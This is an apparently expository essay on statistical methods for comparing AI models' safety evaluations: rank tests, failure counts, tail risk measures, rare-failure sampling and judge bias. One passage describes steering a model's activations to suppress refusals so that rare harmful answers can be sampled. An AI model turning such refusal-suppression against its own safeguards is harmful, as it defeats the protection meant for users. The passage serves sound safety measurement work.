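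In *Evaluation of Noether's Method of Sample Size Determination for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney Test*, Vollandt and Horn (1997) point out that Noether assumed a difference close to the null hypothesis. A θ of 0.51 is very close. If anything, the required sample size may be higher than the formula gives. In *Determining the appropriate sample size for nonparametric tests for location shift*, Hamilton and Collings (1991) found in simulations that the formula tends to underestimate the sample size when one distribution is a shifted copy of the other.

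Counting failures directly takes far fewer observations. If A never fails, B must fail at least five times for Fisher's exact test to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. With equal groups and no real difference in failure rate, the chance that all five failures would come from B is about (½)⁵, or 3.1%, compared with 6.2% for four failures. B has an 80% chance of failing at least five times when the expected number of failures is about 6.7. If B fails 2% of the time, that takes 335 observations per model, or 670 in total.

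| Catastrophic share of B's scores | θ | Total for the rank-sum test | Total for counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.525 | 3,300 | 270 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 20,600 | 670 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 82,400 | 1,340 |
| 0.1% | 0.5005 | 8.2 million | 13,400 |

Halving the failure rate doubles the number of observations needed when counting failures but quadruples the number needed for the rank-sum test, because the test also ranks the ordinary scores, which add only noise. Counting has less of an advantage if model A fails too. Telling a 4% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,800 observations by counting and still takes about 20,600 with the rank-sum test. Counting also requires the evaluator to define failure before seeing the scores, because afterward it is easy to choose the cutoff that makes one model look worst.

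### Ten runs without a failure

If a model fails catastrophically in 1% of its runs, ten runs will miss the problem with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. A clean record does set an upper limit on the failure rate. Like the betting limit after a series of zeros, the exact 95% limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Observations without a failure | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Upper limit on the failure rate |
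|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.30% |

Ten runs without a catastrophe are still compatible with a catastrophe rate of one in four. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent observations without a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful prompts, without jailbreaks. For each prompt, they took one answer at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer.

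| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The order of two models also reversed with more sampling. With few answers per prompt, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen did, but with 1,000 answers per prompt, it gave harmful answers to more prompts than Qwen did.

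With so many answers, however, even a low error rate in the judge matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe prompts would have at least one answer flagged as harmful. Olmo's low figure suggests this judge makes such mistakes less often, at least on Olmo's answers. An evaluator claiming a difference in very rare failures should still have people read the flagged answers.

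### Rank scores that favour the top

A linear rank statistic can give more weight to the highest ranks. The procedure in SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure* calculates the statistic for whichever scores the user specifies. For scores that a program doesn't offer, George Mason University's *Some Comments about Chapter 4 of Hollander & Wolfe* suggests an approximate test based on general formulas for the statistic's mean and variance.

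I. Richard Savage's scores, from 1956, are a common choice. The score for rank i among N observations is

a(i) = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − i + 1).

With 20 runs, the lowest run gets 0.05, the tenth 0.67, the 19th 2.60 and the 20th 3.60. The highest run counts for more than the lowest nine together. Joseph Gastwirth's percentile-modified scores, from 1965, go further, in essence giving zero to every rank below a chosen percentile and then rising in equal steps. If the evaluator scores only the top quarter of 20 runs, ranks 16 to 20 get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

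In the example with ten runs each, these scores weaken the wrong conclusion but don't reverse it. With Savage's scores, the one-sided p-value in favour of B rises from 0.0008 to about 0.03. With Gastwirth's scores for the top quarter, it rises to 0.29. No set of weights can make B's one catastrophic run significant evidence against B, because under the null hypothesis the highest of the 20 safety scores comes from B half the time.

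The gain is considerable with large samples. For the earlier case where 2% of B's scores are catastrophic, the table gives the approximate total number of observations needed for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level.

| Test | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Rank sum | 20,600 |
| Savage scores | 2,900 |
| Gastwirth scores, top 10% | 2,300 |
| Gastwirth scores, top 5% | 1,300 |
| Counting failures | 670 |

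Tail-weighted scores are useful when the evaluator expects trouble at the top but can't define a failure in advance.

Ties at the ceiling of the scale undo the weighting, because tied runs share the average of their scores. Under Savage's scheme, k runs tied at the top each get 1 + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N. With 20 runs, a single highest run gets 3.60, two tied runs get 3.10 each, five get 2.31 and ten get 1.67, while the average over all runs is always 1. Ties affect Gastwirth's scores even more. If ten runs tie at the ceiling and only the top five ranks count, each of the ten gets 1.5 and the other runs get zero, so the test only counts how often each model reached the ceiling. The evaluator can avoid this only by adding higher levels to the scale.

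### The average of the worst 5%

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes, usually the worst 5%. Suppose A always scores 20, while B scores 10 in 98% of cases and 100 in the other 2%. B's average is 11.8, which is below A's. But B's worst 5% includes the 2% of cases at 100 and another 3% at 10, so its CVaR is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10)/5, or 46, compared with 20 for A.

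*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with one response per prompt. Three AI judges rate each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The paper converts these ratings to four numbers h between 0 and 1 and sums −log(1 − h) over them. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so an h of 0.5 adds 0.7 and an h of 0.99 adds 4.6.

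Ranking models by their average score can give a different order from ranking them by their worst responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower (better) average than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463, but its worst 5% of responses have a higher average, 3.78 against 3.50. The 95% intervals for these two tail averages overlap widely (3.30 to 4.25 for Claude, 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini), so the difference in order may be noise.

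It is also the only reversal. The other nine models have the same place in both rankings, so on these prompts the average was a good guide to the worst 5%. The main results include no pair of models with similar averages and a more than twofold difference in tail exposure, although Abhishek and colleagues write that such differences can occur. Their example of a "decision flip" is GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat, with averages of 1.21 and 1.30 and tail averages of 5.29 and 5.73. Both measures put these two models in the same order, and the interval for the difference in their tails, from −0.23 to 1.25, includes zero.

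Tail averages are also harder to estimate, because the worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models by CVaR, compared with 48 by signed-rank tests on all the prompts, even though only the signed-rank tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Their bootstrap intervals assume that the prompts are independent and represent the cases of interest. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the intervals also can't show how much its answers would vary if the prompt were repeated. An average of the worst 5% isn't meaningful for ten run scores, since 5% of ten runs is half a run.

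### Stochastic dominance

An evaluator can ask whether one model is at least as safe at every cutoff, instead of choosing a single cutoff such as 5%. B has first-order dominance over A if, for every harm level t, B exceeds t no more often than A does. Second-order dominance requires only that, for every p from 0 to 100, the average of B's worst p% is no higher than A's. At p = 100 this compares the ordinary averages, and at p = 5 it compares the CVaRs. In the last example, neither model dominates the other, because B has the lower average and A has the lower CVaR.

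In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues developed tests for both kinds of dominance. Dominance at every cutoff is almost impossible to establish from data, so they measure how badly it fails. For first-order dominance, they compare the two models' scores percentile by percentile and square the differences. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared difference that comes from percentiles where the supposedly safer model is worse. The ratio is 0 if that model dominates perfectly and 1 if the other model does. With two models, the relative version of the test ranks the one with a ratio below ½ higher.

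They applied the tests to 12 models on about 5,000 instructions, and to five models with about 200,000 text completions each, ten per prompt. In the first study, the usual leaderboard measure, the mean win rate, ranked Flan-T5 sixth, while the dominance tests ranked it near the bottom. The mean win rate measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much, a limitation it shares with θ. In the second study, which measured toxic language, first-order and second-order dominance gave the same overall ranking.

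The second-order ratio is less sensitive to catastrophes than its name suggests. For the model that scores 100 in 2% of cases, the first-order ratio is

(0.02 × 80²) / (0.02 × 80² + 0.98 × 10²) = 0.57,

so the test prefers A. The second-order version compares running totals of harm, starting from the worst cases. B's total is higher than A's over the worst 18% of cases and lower over the other 82%, where the gap grows much larger. The ratio is only 0.008, so the test strongly prefers B. An evaluator who cares about the worst cases should therefore plot the two curves and look at their left end, because the ratio can hide what happens there.

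Besides a large sample, the tests from Nitsure and colleagues need bounded scores with a smooth density, which excludes judge ratings with five levels. Their p-values rely on the central limit theorem and a bootstrap estimate of the variance. To combine several metrics, Nitsure and colleagues first replace each score with its percentile among all the models' scores. This puts the metrics on a common scale but discards the size of an extreme score, as ranking does.

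Combining metrics into one number also hides whether failures occur together. A response that is both toxic and threatening may be worse than two responses with one fault each. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the first-order test to several metrics at once. One model dominates another if their outcomes can be paired so that the first model's outcome is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The theory requires scores with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. Any bounded harm scale meets this requirement, but money lost in accidents may not. The test also relies on large-sample theory and the bootstrap, so it can't make a comparison of ten runs reliable.

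### Making rare failures more common

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, ordinary sampling needs tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often and correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.1, and the original gives it with probability 0.00001. Each time the answer appears, it counts as 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001 of a failure. The average over all draws estimates the original model's failure rate without bias.

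Angell and colleagues build the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to make refusals less likely. They tune the vector's strength so that the altered model still produces the sort of harmful answers the original would. With 1,000 answers per prompt, their estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, and 500 can be enough for failure rates near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through an online service.

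Their estimates also show that a failure rate is specific to a prompt's wording. For one prompt about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the larger Llama model's estimated rate was about one in eight million, but an innocent-looking paraphrase raised it to 28%. Rewriting the prompts can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, even if the sampling error for every prompt is tiny.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare prompts instead of rare answers, using a method that needs no access to the weights. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the most extreme responses. It then generates 900 variations, accepting only those whose responses are at least as extreme as the cutoff for those 100, and repeats the process. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.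 For example, if 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the third set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002.

The method was tested on runaway responses, not harmful ones. The estimated rate of responses of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4, after 1,900 evaluations, and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, after 3,700. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, so this is not a clean comparison. A small helper model generated the prompts as strings of tokens, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

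The choice of helper can reverse a comparison. When each model served as its own helper, and so received different prompts, Mistral-7B produced runaway responses to 1.9% of prompts and Nemotron-9B to 55%. When both received the same prompts from one helper, the rates were 9.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.9% for Nemotron-9B.

Applying this method to harm would require a finely graded score. If 95% of responses are refusals with a score of zero, the first round can't select a worst 10%, because all but a few harmful responses are tied. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias their estimates and that their software doesn't correct for this. They checked the method's accuracy only for events common enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

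### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Even these methods can't test every prompt a model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts will be. It measures the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest values.

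The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under its assumptions, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have a p of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of ⅔. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a p of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. This risk might be detectable even if the evaluation contains no failures.

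In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled at least 100 full answers for each of 10,000 prompts, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

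The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which will not be true if attackers adapt to the model. It also assumes that the ten worst test prompts already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Because the fit uses only ten points, another sample of prompts can give a noticeably different forecast, and Jones and colleagues provide no error bars.

In one of their experiments, they used such forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts for a fixed budget. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. Such a forecast can indicate that a model's worst failures are still to come, but it would be weak evidence that one of two similar models is safer.

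## How the tests perform on evaluation data and judge ratings

In September 2026, Arawjo measured the false positive rates and power of several tests on data that resemble AI evaluations. The results mostly support rank and permutation tests. They also show a larger problem. A judge's errors can produce a tiny p-value even when the two models are equally harmful.

### Four paired tests on 20 to 100 items

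Arawjo simulated two models answering the same items, with three kinds of score: yes-or-no, continuous between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The simulations covered bell-shaped, lopsided and two-humped distributions, and some with many scores at the minimum, including one where 70% of the continuous scores were exactly zero. Arawjo also varied how closely the two models' scores on an item were related, and set the true difference between the models to zero, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. Arawjo simulated 300 datasets for each combination.

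The table gives the false positive rate at a nominal 5%, followed by the power.

| Test | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Continuous scores | Yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 4.1%, 47% | 4.8%, 54% | 2.7%, 35% |
| Permutation | 2.7%, 43% | 4.8%, 54% | 1.0%, 28% |
| Sign | 2.5%, 41% | 3.2%, 44% | 1.0%, 28% |
| Paired t | 4.7%, 49% | 4.9%, 54% | 2.8%, 37% |

The overall rates for ratings seem to include some samples of fewer than 20 items, because the signed-rank test's rate was 4.5% at 20 items and 4.9% at 100. The highest rate in any single combination was about 9% for both the signed-rank test and the t-test, which is about the maximum that chance alone would produce across several hundred combinations with 300 datasets each.

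Arawjo repeated the comparison on real benchmark results, drawing small samples of items from larger benchmarks. He randomly swapped the two models' scores on each item to create data with no true difference. On continuous scores, all four tests had false positive rates below 5%, and their power was 70% for the signed-rank test, 72% for the permutation test, 64% for the sign test and 73% for the t-test. He found no large benchmarks with 1–5 ratings, so the results for ratings come only from simulation.

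The t-test did at least as well as the rank tests on every kind of score. With about 20 or more items, the usual worry about applying it to ratings seems exaggerated, at least for average error rates. Arawjo still recommends the signed-rank test for ratings and continuous scores because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, doesn't assume a normal distribution and is familiar to researchers. For yes-or-no scores, he recommends McNemar's test with a mid-p-value.

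Safety scores are often more extreme than these. In the simulated ratings closest to the floor, about half the scores were 1, but a well-behaved model may get a 1 on at least 95% of prompts. The yes-or-no simulations included rates of 2%, but the table averages them with much higher ones. If two models each comply with 2% of 100 prompts, independently of each other, they disagree on about four prompts on average. An exact test needs at least six disagreements to reject the null hypothesis, so it will rarely do so.

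### Why the permutation test rejects less often

On 1–5 ratings, the signed-rank test has four percentage points more power than the permutation test, but this probably has little to do with ranks. The paper doesn't explain how its tests treat ties and zero differences. With yes-or-no scores, however, all nonzero differences have the same size, so an exact signed-rank test would give the same p-value as the sign test. The permutation test does match the sign test on these scores, but the signed-rank test rejects nearly three times as often, so it must be using a large-sample approximation.

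Suppose the ratings of models A and B differ on 11 of 20 prompts, always by one level, and B is worse on nine of the 11. The exact two-sided p-value is 134/2,048, or 0.065. The normal approximation gives (9 − 2)/√11 = 2.11 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.035, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only under the approximation.

The next table shows the true false positive rate of each method at a nominal 5%, still assuming that every difference is one level.

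| Prompts with different ratings | Exact | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 13 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

The columns average 2.2% and 4.5%, which match Arawjo's rates for the permutation and signed-rank tests at 20 items. The match is partly luck, since real ratings can differ by more than one level, but it shows that the approximation is enough to explain a gap of this size. The gap disappears on continuous scores, which have few ties.

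The signed-rank test gets its extra power by using more of the permitted 5% false-positive rate. Its false-positive rate is below 5% on average but exceeds 5% for some patterns of ties. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for a particular dataset should use the exact version, which has a few points less power. For a routine comparison of 50 prompts, either version is reasonable.

These simulations don't show how the signed-rank test performs in the earlier case of a model that is slightly better on most prompts and much worse on a few. With no true difference, the two simulated models have the same distribution of scores, and randomly swapping real scores has a similar effect. The differences are then symmetric around zero, as the test assumes.

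### Fifteen items or five runs?

Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, although an exact signed-rank test can reach significance with six. He says the cutoff is only loosely based on the simulations. He thinks it becomes hardest to control false positives without losing power at about 15 items.

A p-value from six items can be valid under the exact theory, but Arawjo is right that such a test is seldom useful. Suppose scores are bell-shaped, the models' averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations, and their scores on the same item have a correlation of 0.75, which is typical of Arawjo's benchmark data. With six items, the exact signed-rank test detects the difference 13% of the time. With 15 items, a paired t-test detects it about half the time.

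The same cutoff would be too strict for runs, because each run averages many responses. If a run has 200 prompts and the responses vary independently, the standard deviation of a run's average is at most 1/√200, or 7%, of the standard deviation of a single score. The smaller of Arawjo's two effects, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations of a single score, is then at least 2.8 standard deviations of a run's average. Four or five runs per model have a reasonable chance of detecting a difference that large, though the result would apply only to those 200 prompts.

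The study compares paired items and doesn't test comparisons of two models from a few runs each. Arawjo leaves validating his methods for repeated runs to later work. An evaluator with five runs per model has to rely on the exact theory, which assumes that the runs are independent and have similar spread.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows the risk of evaluating with only a few prompts. He gave a small model eight versions of an instruction for sorting support tickets and scored each on 120 tickets. He then repeatedly drew 20 tickets to simulate a small evaluation. In 43% of the draws, the version that scored highest was not the best one. With the intervals he recommends, adjusted for all 28 comparisons, he could rule out the worst version in only 3% of the draws, compared with 97% when he used 80 tickets.

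He also warns against bootstrap confidence intervals for fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no scores, standard 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. His warning reverses the earlier advice in PyPI's *evalstats*, the download page for version 0.2.0 of the software, to use a bootstrap method for most scores. That page also describes bootstrap p-values as more robust than those of the signed-rank test. Analyses from old and new versions may therefore disagree.

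### Complete runs as the sample

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, treats each complete run of a benchmark as one observation, as exact theory suggests for repeated evaluations. He illustrates this with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a run's score is the share of problems solved. Higher scores are better, and they measure skill instead of safety, but the statistical problem is the same. Ortin recommends reporting the average, the spread between runs, a confidence interval and an effect size, so that readers don't have to rely on a p-value alone.

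In his method, the evaluator chooses a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the confidence interval and a token budget, then adds runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. With a t-interval and a maximum width of ten percentage points, a model needs three runs if their standard deviation is two points and seven if it is five.

This gives more runs to the model whose scores vary more, which is safer for a rank-sum test than the reverse. But it reduces the test's power, and the p-value is no longer exact, because the proof of exactness assumes that the number of runs doesn't depend on the scores, and here it does. This probably affects false positives much less than stopping when a result becomes significant, since the width of an interval doesn't show which model is ahead.

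Stopping once the interval is narrow enough also works poorly with very few runs, because their scores can fall close together by luck. If the minimum is three runs and a model's scores have a true standard deviation of five points, testing will stop after three runs about 15% of the time, with an interval that is much too narrow. For scores that don't look normal, Ortin uses a bootstrap interval, which Arawjo's results suggest is too narrow in small samples.

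An evaluator can keep most of the benefit by using this procedure in a pilot study to estimate roughly how much each model's scores vary. The evaluator then chooses the same number of runs for both models and collects new data for the test.

Ortin's opening example exaggerates how many runs a 164-problem benchmark needs. His three hypothetical models have standard deviations of 15 to 34 points between runs. If a model's chance of solving each problem stays the same from run to run and its answers are independent, the standard deviation on 164 problems can't exceed 3.9 points. A much larger standard deviation would suggest that something changed between runs, such as the service or the software, and more runs would not fix that.

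### What the judge adds to the comparison

All these tests compare the judge's scores, and the judge may be wrong about how harmful an answer is. Suppose it rates long answers as more harmful than short ones that contain the same information, and B writes longer answers than A. B's scores will be higher even if its answers are no more harmful. A rank test will correctly find that the scores differ, and adding runs will only strengthen this misleading result.

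Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much a judge's instructions affect its ratings. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rated the same responses using 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis or a single overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

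The judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. The prompts that produced these two rates differ in wording, structure and persona, but changing only the wording raised the rate from 13.3% to 33.3%. Across the six models, the average range was 13.4 points over all 12 prompts and 10.8 points when only the wording changed. GPT-4.1 was much less affected, with a range of 2.1 points.

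Changing the prompt can also reverse the order of two models. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% vs. 5.8%) but a lower one under another (15.0% vs. 16.8%). Large differences were more stable, since DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which were a quarter of the list. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. It is hard to define when a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a change in the prompt's wording could easily change the verdict. An evaluation of more clear-cut harms might be much less sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

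The choice of judge can also decide whether a result is significant. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI systems that search the literature and write research reports, using 65 questions and two judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's system scored 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620, and a paired permutation test gave p = 0.003. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the scores were 0.810 and 0.771, and the p-value was 0.219. Both judges rated Gemini's system better, but the difference was significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

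A permutation test can't detect this problem, because every label assignment uses scores from the same judge and instructions. An evaluator can rescore the responses with several reasonable judge prompts and repeat the test for each. A difference that holds under all of them is more convincing. But these extra scores come from the same responses, so they don't count as extra runs.

### False positives at high human–judge agreement

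Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its scores with human ratings. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is what chance would produce and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 "substantial" and then use the judge's scores as if people had given them.

Arawjo tested this practice by simulating judges with random errors and a bias that differed between the two groups. With equally good groups, tests on the judge's 1–5 ratings produced the most false positives when agreement between judge and human was between 0.8 and 0.9, measured by weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the false positive rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human. On yes-or-no scores, it fell as agreement rose but was still about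 37% at a κ of 0.81.

This happens because random errors make a bias harder to detect. Suppose each model gives 200 responses, human scores have the same bell-shaped distribution for both, and the judge scores B's responses too high by 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the effect of making the judge less noisy.

| Judge's random error (standard deviations) | Correlation with human scores | False positive rate |
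|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |

The most accurate judge gives the most false positives because the bias is clearest in its scores. The bias barely affects agreement, because 0.3 standard deviations is small compared with the differences between individual responses, but it matters a lot when comparing averages.

On a 1–5 scale, the false positive rate falls again near perfect agreement, which Arawjo links to rounding. Suppose a response deserves a 3 and the judge's scores are biased 0.3 points too high before rounding. With very small random errors, say 0.1 points, the judge still gives a 3 almost every time. With errors of 0.3 points, it gives a 4 about a quarter of the time, so the bias shows up in the average score.

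If a judge has no bias between the two models, the tests keep their false positive rate at about 5% at any level of agreement. But the usual agreement figures don't show whether the judge has such a bias, so an evaluator should at least compare the judge's average error on A's responses with its average error on B's.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained human raters (κ = 0.66). In rank tests, the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and essays on distance learning scored significantly lower than essays on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The human raters' scores for the same 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

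### A Mann–Whitney test with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of judge scores. Researchers had mainly applied it to averages and similar quantities before Arawjo adapted it to several rank tests, including the Mann–Whitney test.

The evaluator first picks a random sample of each model's responses for people to rate. This gives three estimates of the relative effect θ: one from the human ratings, one from the judge's scores for the same responses, and one from the judge's scores for all the other responses. The corrected estimate is

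θ̂ = θ̂(human) + λ × [θ̂(judge, other responses) − θ̂(judge, labelled responses)].

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the judge's scores predict the human ratings well. Suppose the estimate from the human ratings is 0.52, and the estimates from the judge's scores are 0.66 for the labelled responses and 0.64 for the unlabelled ones. With λ = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.66) = 0.51. B would have looked clearly more harmful on the judge's scores alone. Any bias that affects both sets of judge scores equally cancels out.

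In simulations with randomly chosen labels, the corrected test had an average false positive rate of 4.9%, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary test on judge scores. On real judge data, the rates were 5.2% and 63.7%. Most evaluators should expect a rate below 63.7% from the ordinary test, because Arawjo deliberately scored each group with a different judge. The corrected test also had more power than a test on the human ratings alone, 38% against 17% for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

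The software requires at least 15 human labels per model, and Arawjo recommends 30. How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ratings (for a rank test, the correlation between ranks). With n labelled responses out of N, the effective number of human labels is roughly

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

With 30 human labels, 300 responses scored by the judge and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective number of human labels is 30/0.64, or about 47, so the judge's scores add the equivalent of about 17 human labels. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2.

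The labels are much less informative when harmful responses are rare. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 will usually include none. The judge may then agree with the human labels on every response in the sample, and the correction will assume that the judge makes no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per model, one in each direction, so that the method allows for some error. This is only a stopgap, because a reliable correction would need hundreds of labels.

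The evaluator has to choose the responses to label at random. Labelling only those the judge flagged would find more harmful responses, but the sample would no longer be random. When the labelled responses in the simulations were not sampled at random, the corrected Mann–Whitney test's false positive rate reached 25.5% in the worst case. The evaluator also has to keep the labelled responses separate from any used to improve the judge's prompt, because otherwise the judge would look more accurate than it is.

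The correction replaces an exact test with an approximate one, and it works on responses instead of runs. It can't help with a comparison of five run scores, and it has the same problem with unequal spread as the ordinary test. When both models answer the same prompts, the corrected signed-rank test is usually a better fit, but it requires people to rate both models' responses to each sampled prompt.

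### Finer ratings as a cure for ties

Asking the judge for decimals may not prevent ties. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier research in which judges gave many responses the same whole number even when the instructions asked for decimals. An alternative is to average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it before writing one. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the response gets 4.4. Another response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 4.1, although the most likely rating is 4 for both.

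This method has an advantage if the judge normally picks its rating at random from these probabilities. The average rating is then what the evaluator would get by asking the judge many times and averaging its answers, so it removes one source of noise without extra calls. If the judge always writes its most likely rating, the probabilities instead add new information that may or may not be related to harm.

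The permutation test remains valid with finer scores. If the decimals are pure noise, ranking them is much like breaking ties at random. The smallest possible p-value goes down, but the evaluator learns nothing more about which model is safer.

Decimals that reflect the judge's biases are worse than noise. If a judge is slightly biased against B's style, rounding may hide the bias and leave both models with the same whole-number ratings, but with decimals every B response can score a little higher than A's. Suppose both models refuse every prompt in five runs each, but B's refusals are wordier and its runs average 1.0003 while A's average 1.0001. On whole numbers, all ten runs tie and the p-value is 1, but with decimals every B run scores higher than every A run and the p-value is 0.008, although neither model gave a harmful answer.

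The benefit of decimal ratings is also limited when ratings are already well spread, because ties then reduce a rank test's power only slightly in large samples. Ties reduce power much more when most ratings are at the bottom of the scale, but decimals are least likely to be meaningful there, because one complete refusal is no more harmful than another.

Current judges may be too imprecise for small decimal differences in their ratings to be trustworthy. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge on 100 artificial conversations with four graded criteria. It matched the reference label exactly in only 38–58% of cases, depending on the criterion, but was within one level in 85–93%. Their software deliberately omits continuous ratings and uses a few clearly described levels. That seems a sensible default for harm scores too, especially if the top of the scale separates serious from catastrophic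 answers.

An evaluator who wants to use ratings with decimals can test them by collecting pairs of responses with the same whole-number rating, ideally one from each model, and asking people which response in each pair is more harmful without showing them the decimals. If the decimals match people's choices much more than half the time, they add information. Otherwise, the evaluator should round the scores to the smallest difference that matters before ranking them, and accept the ties.
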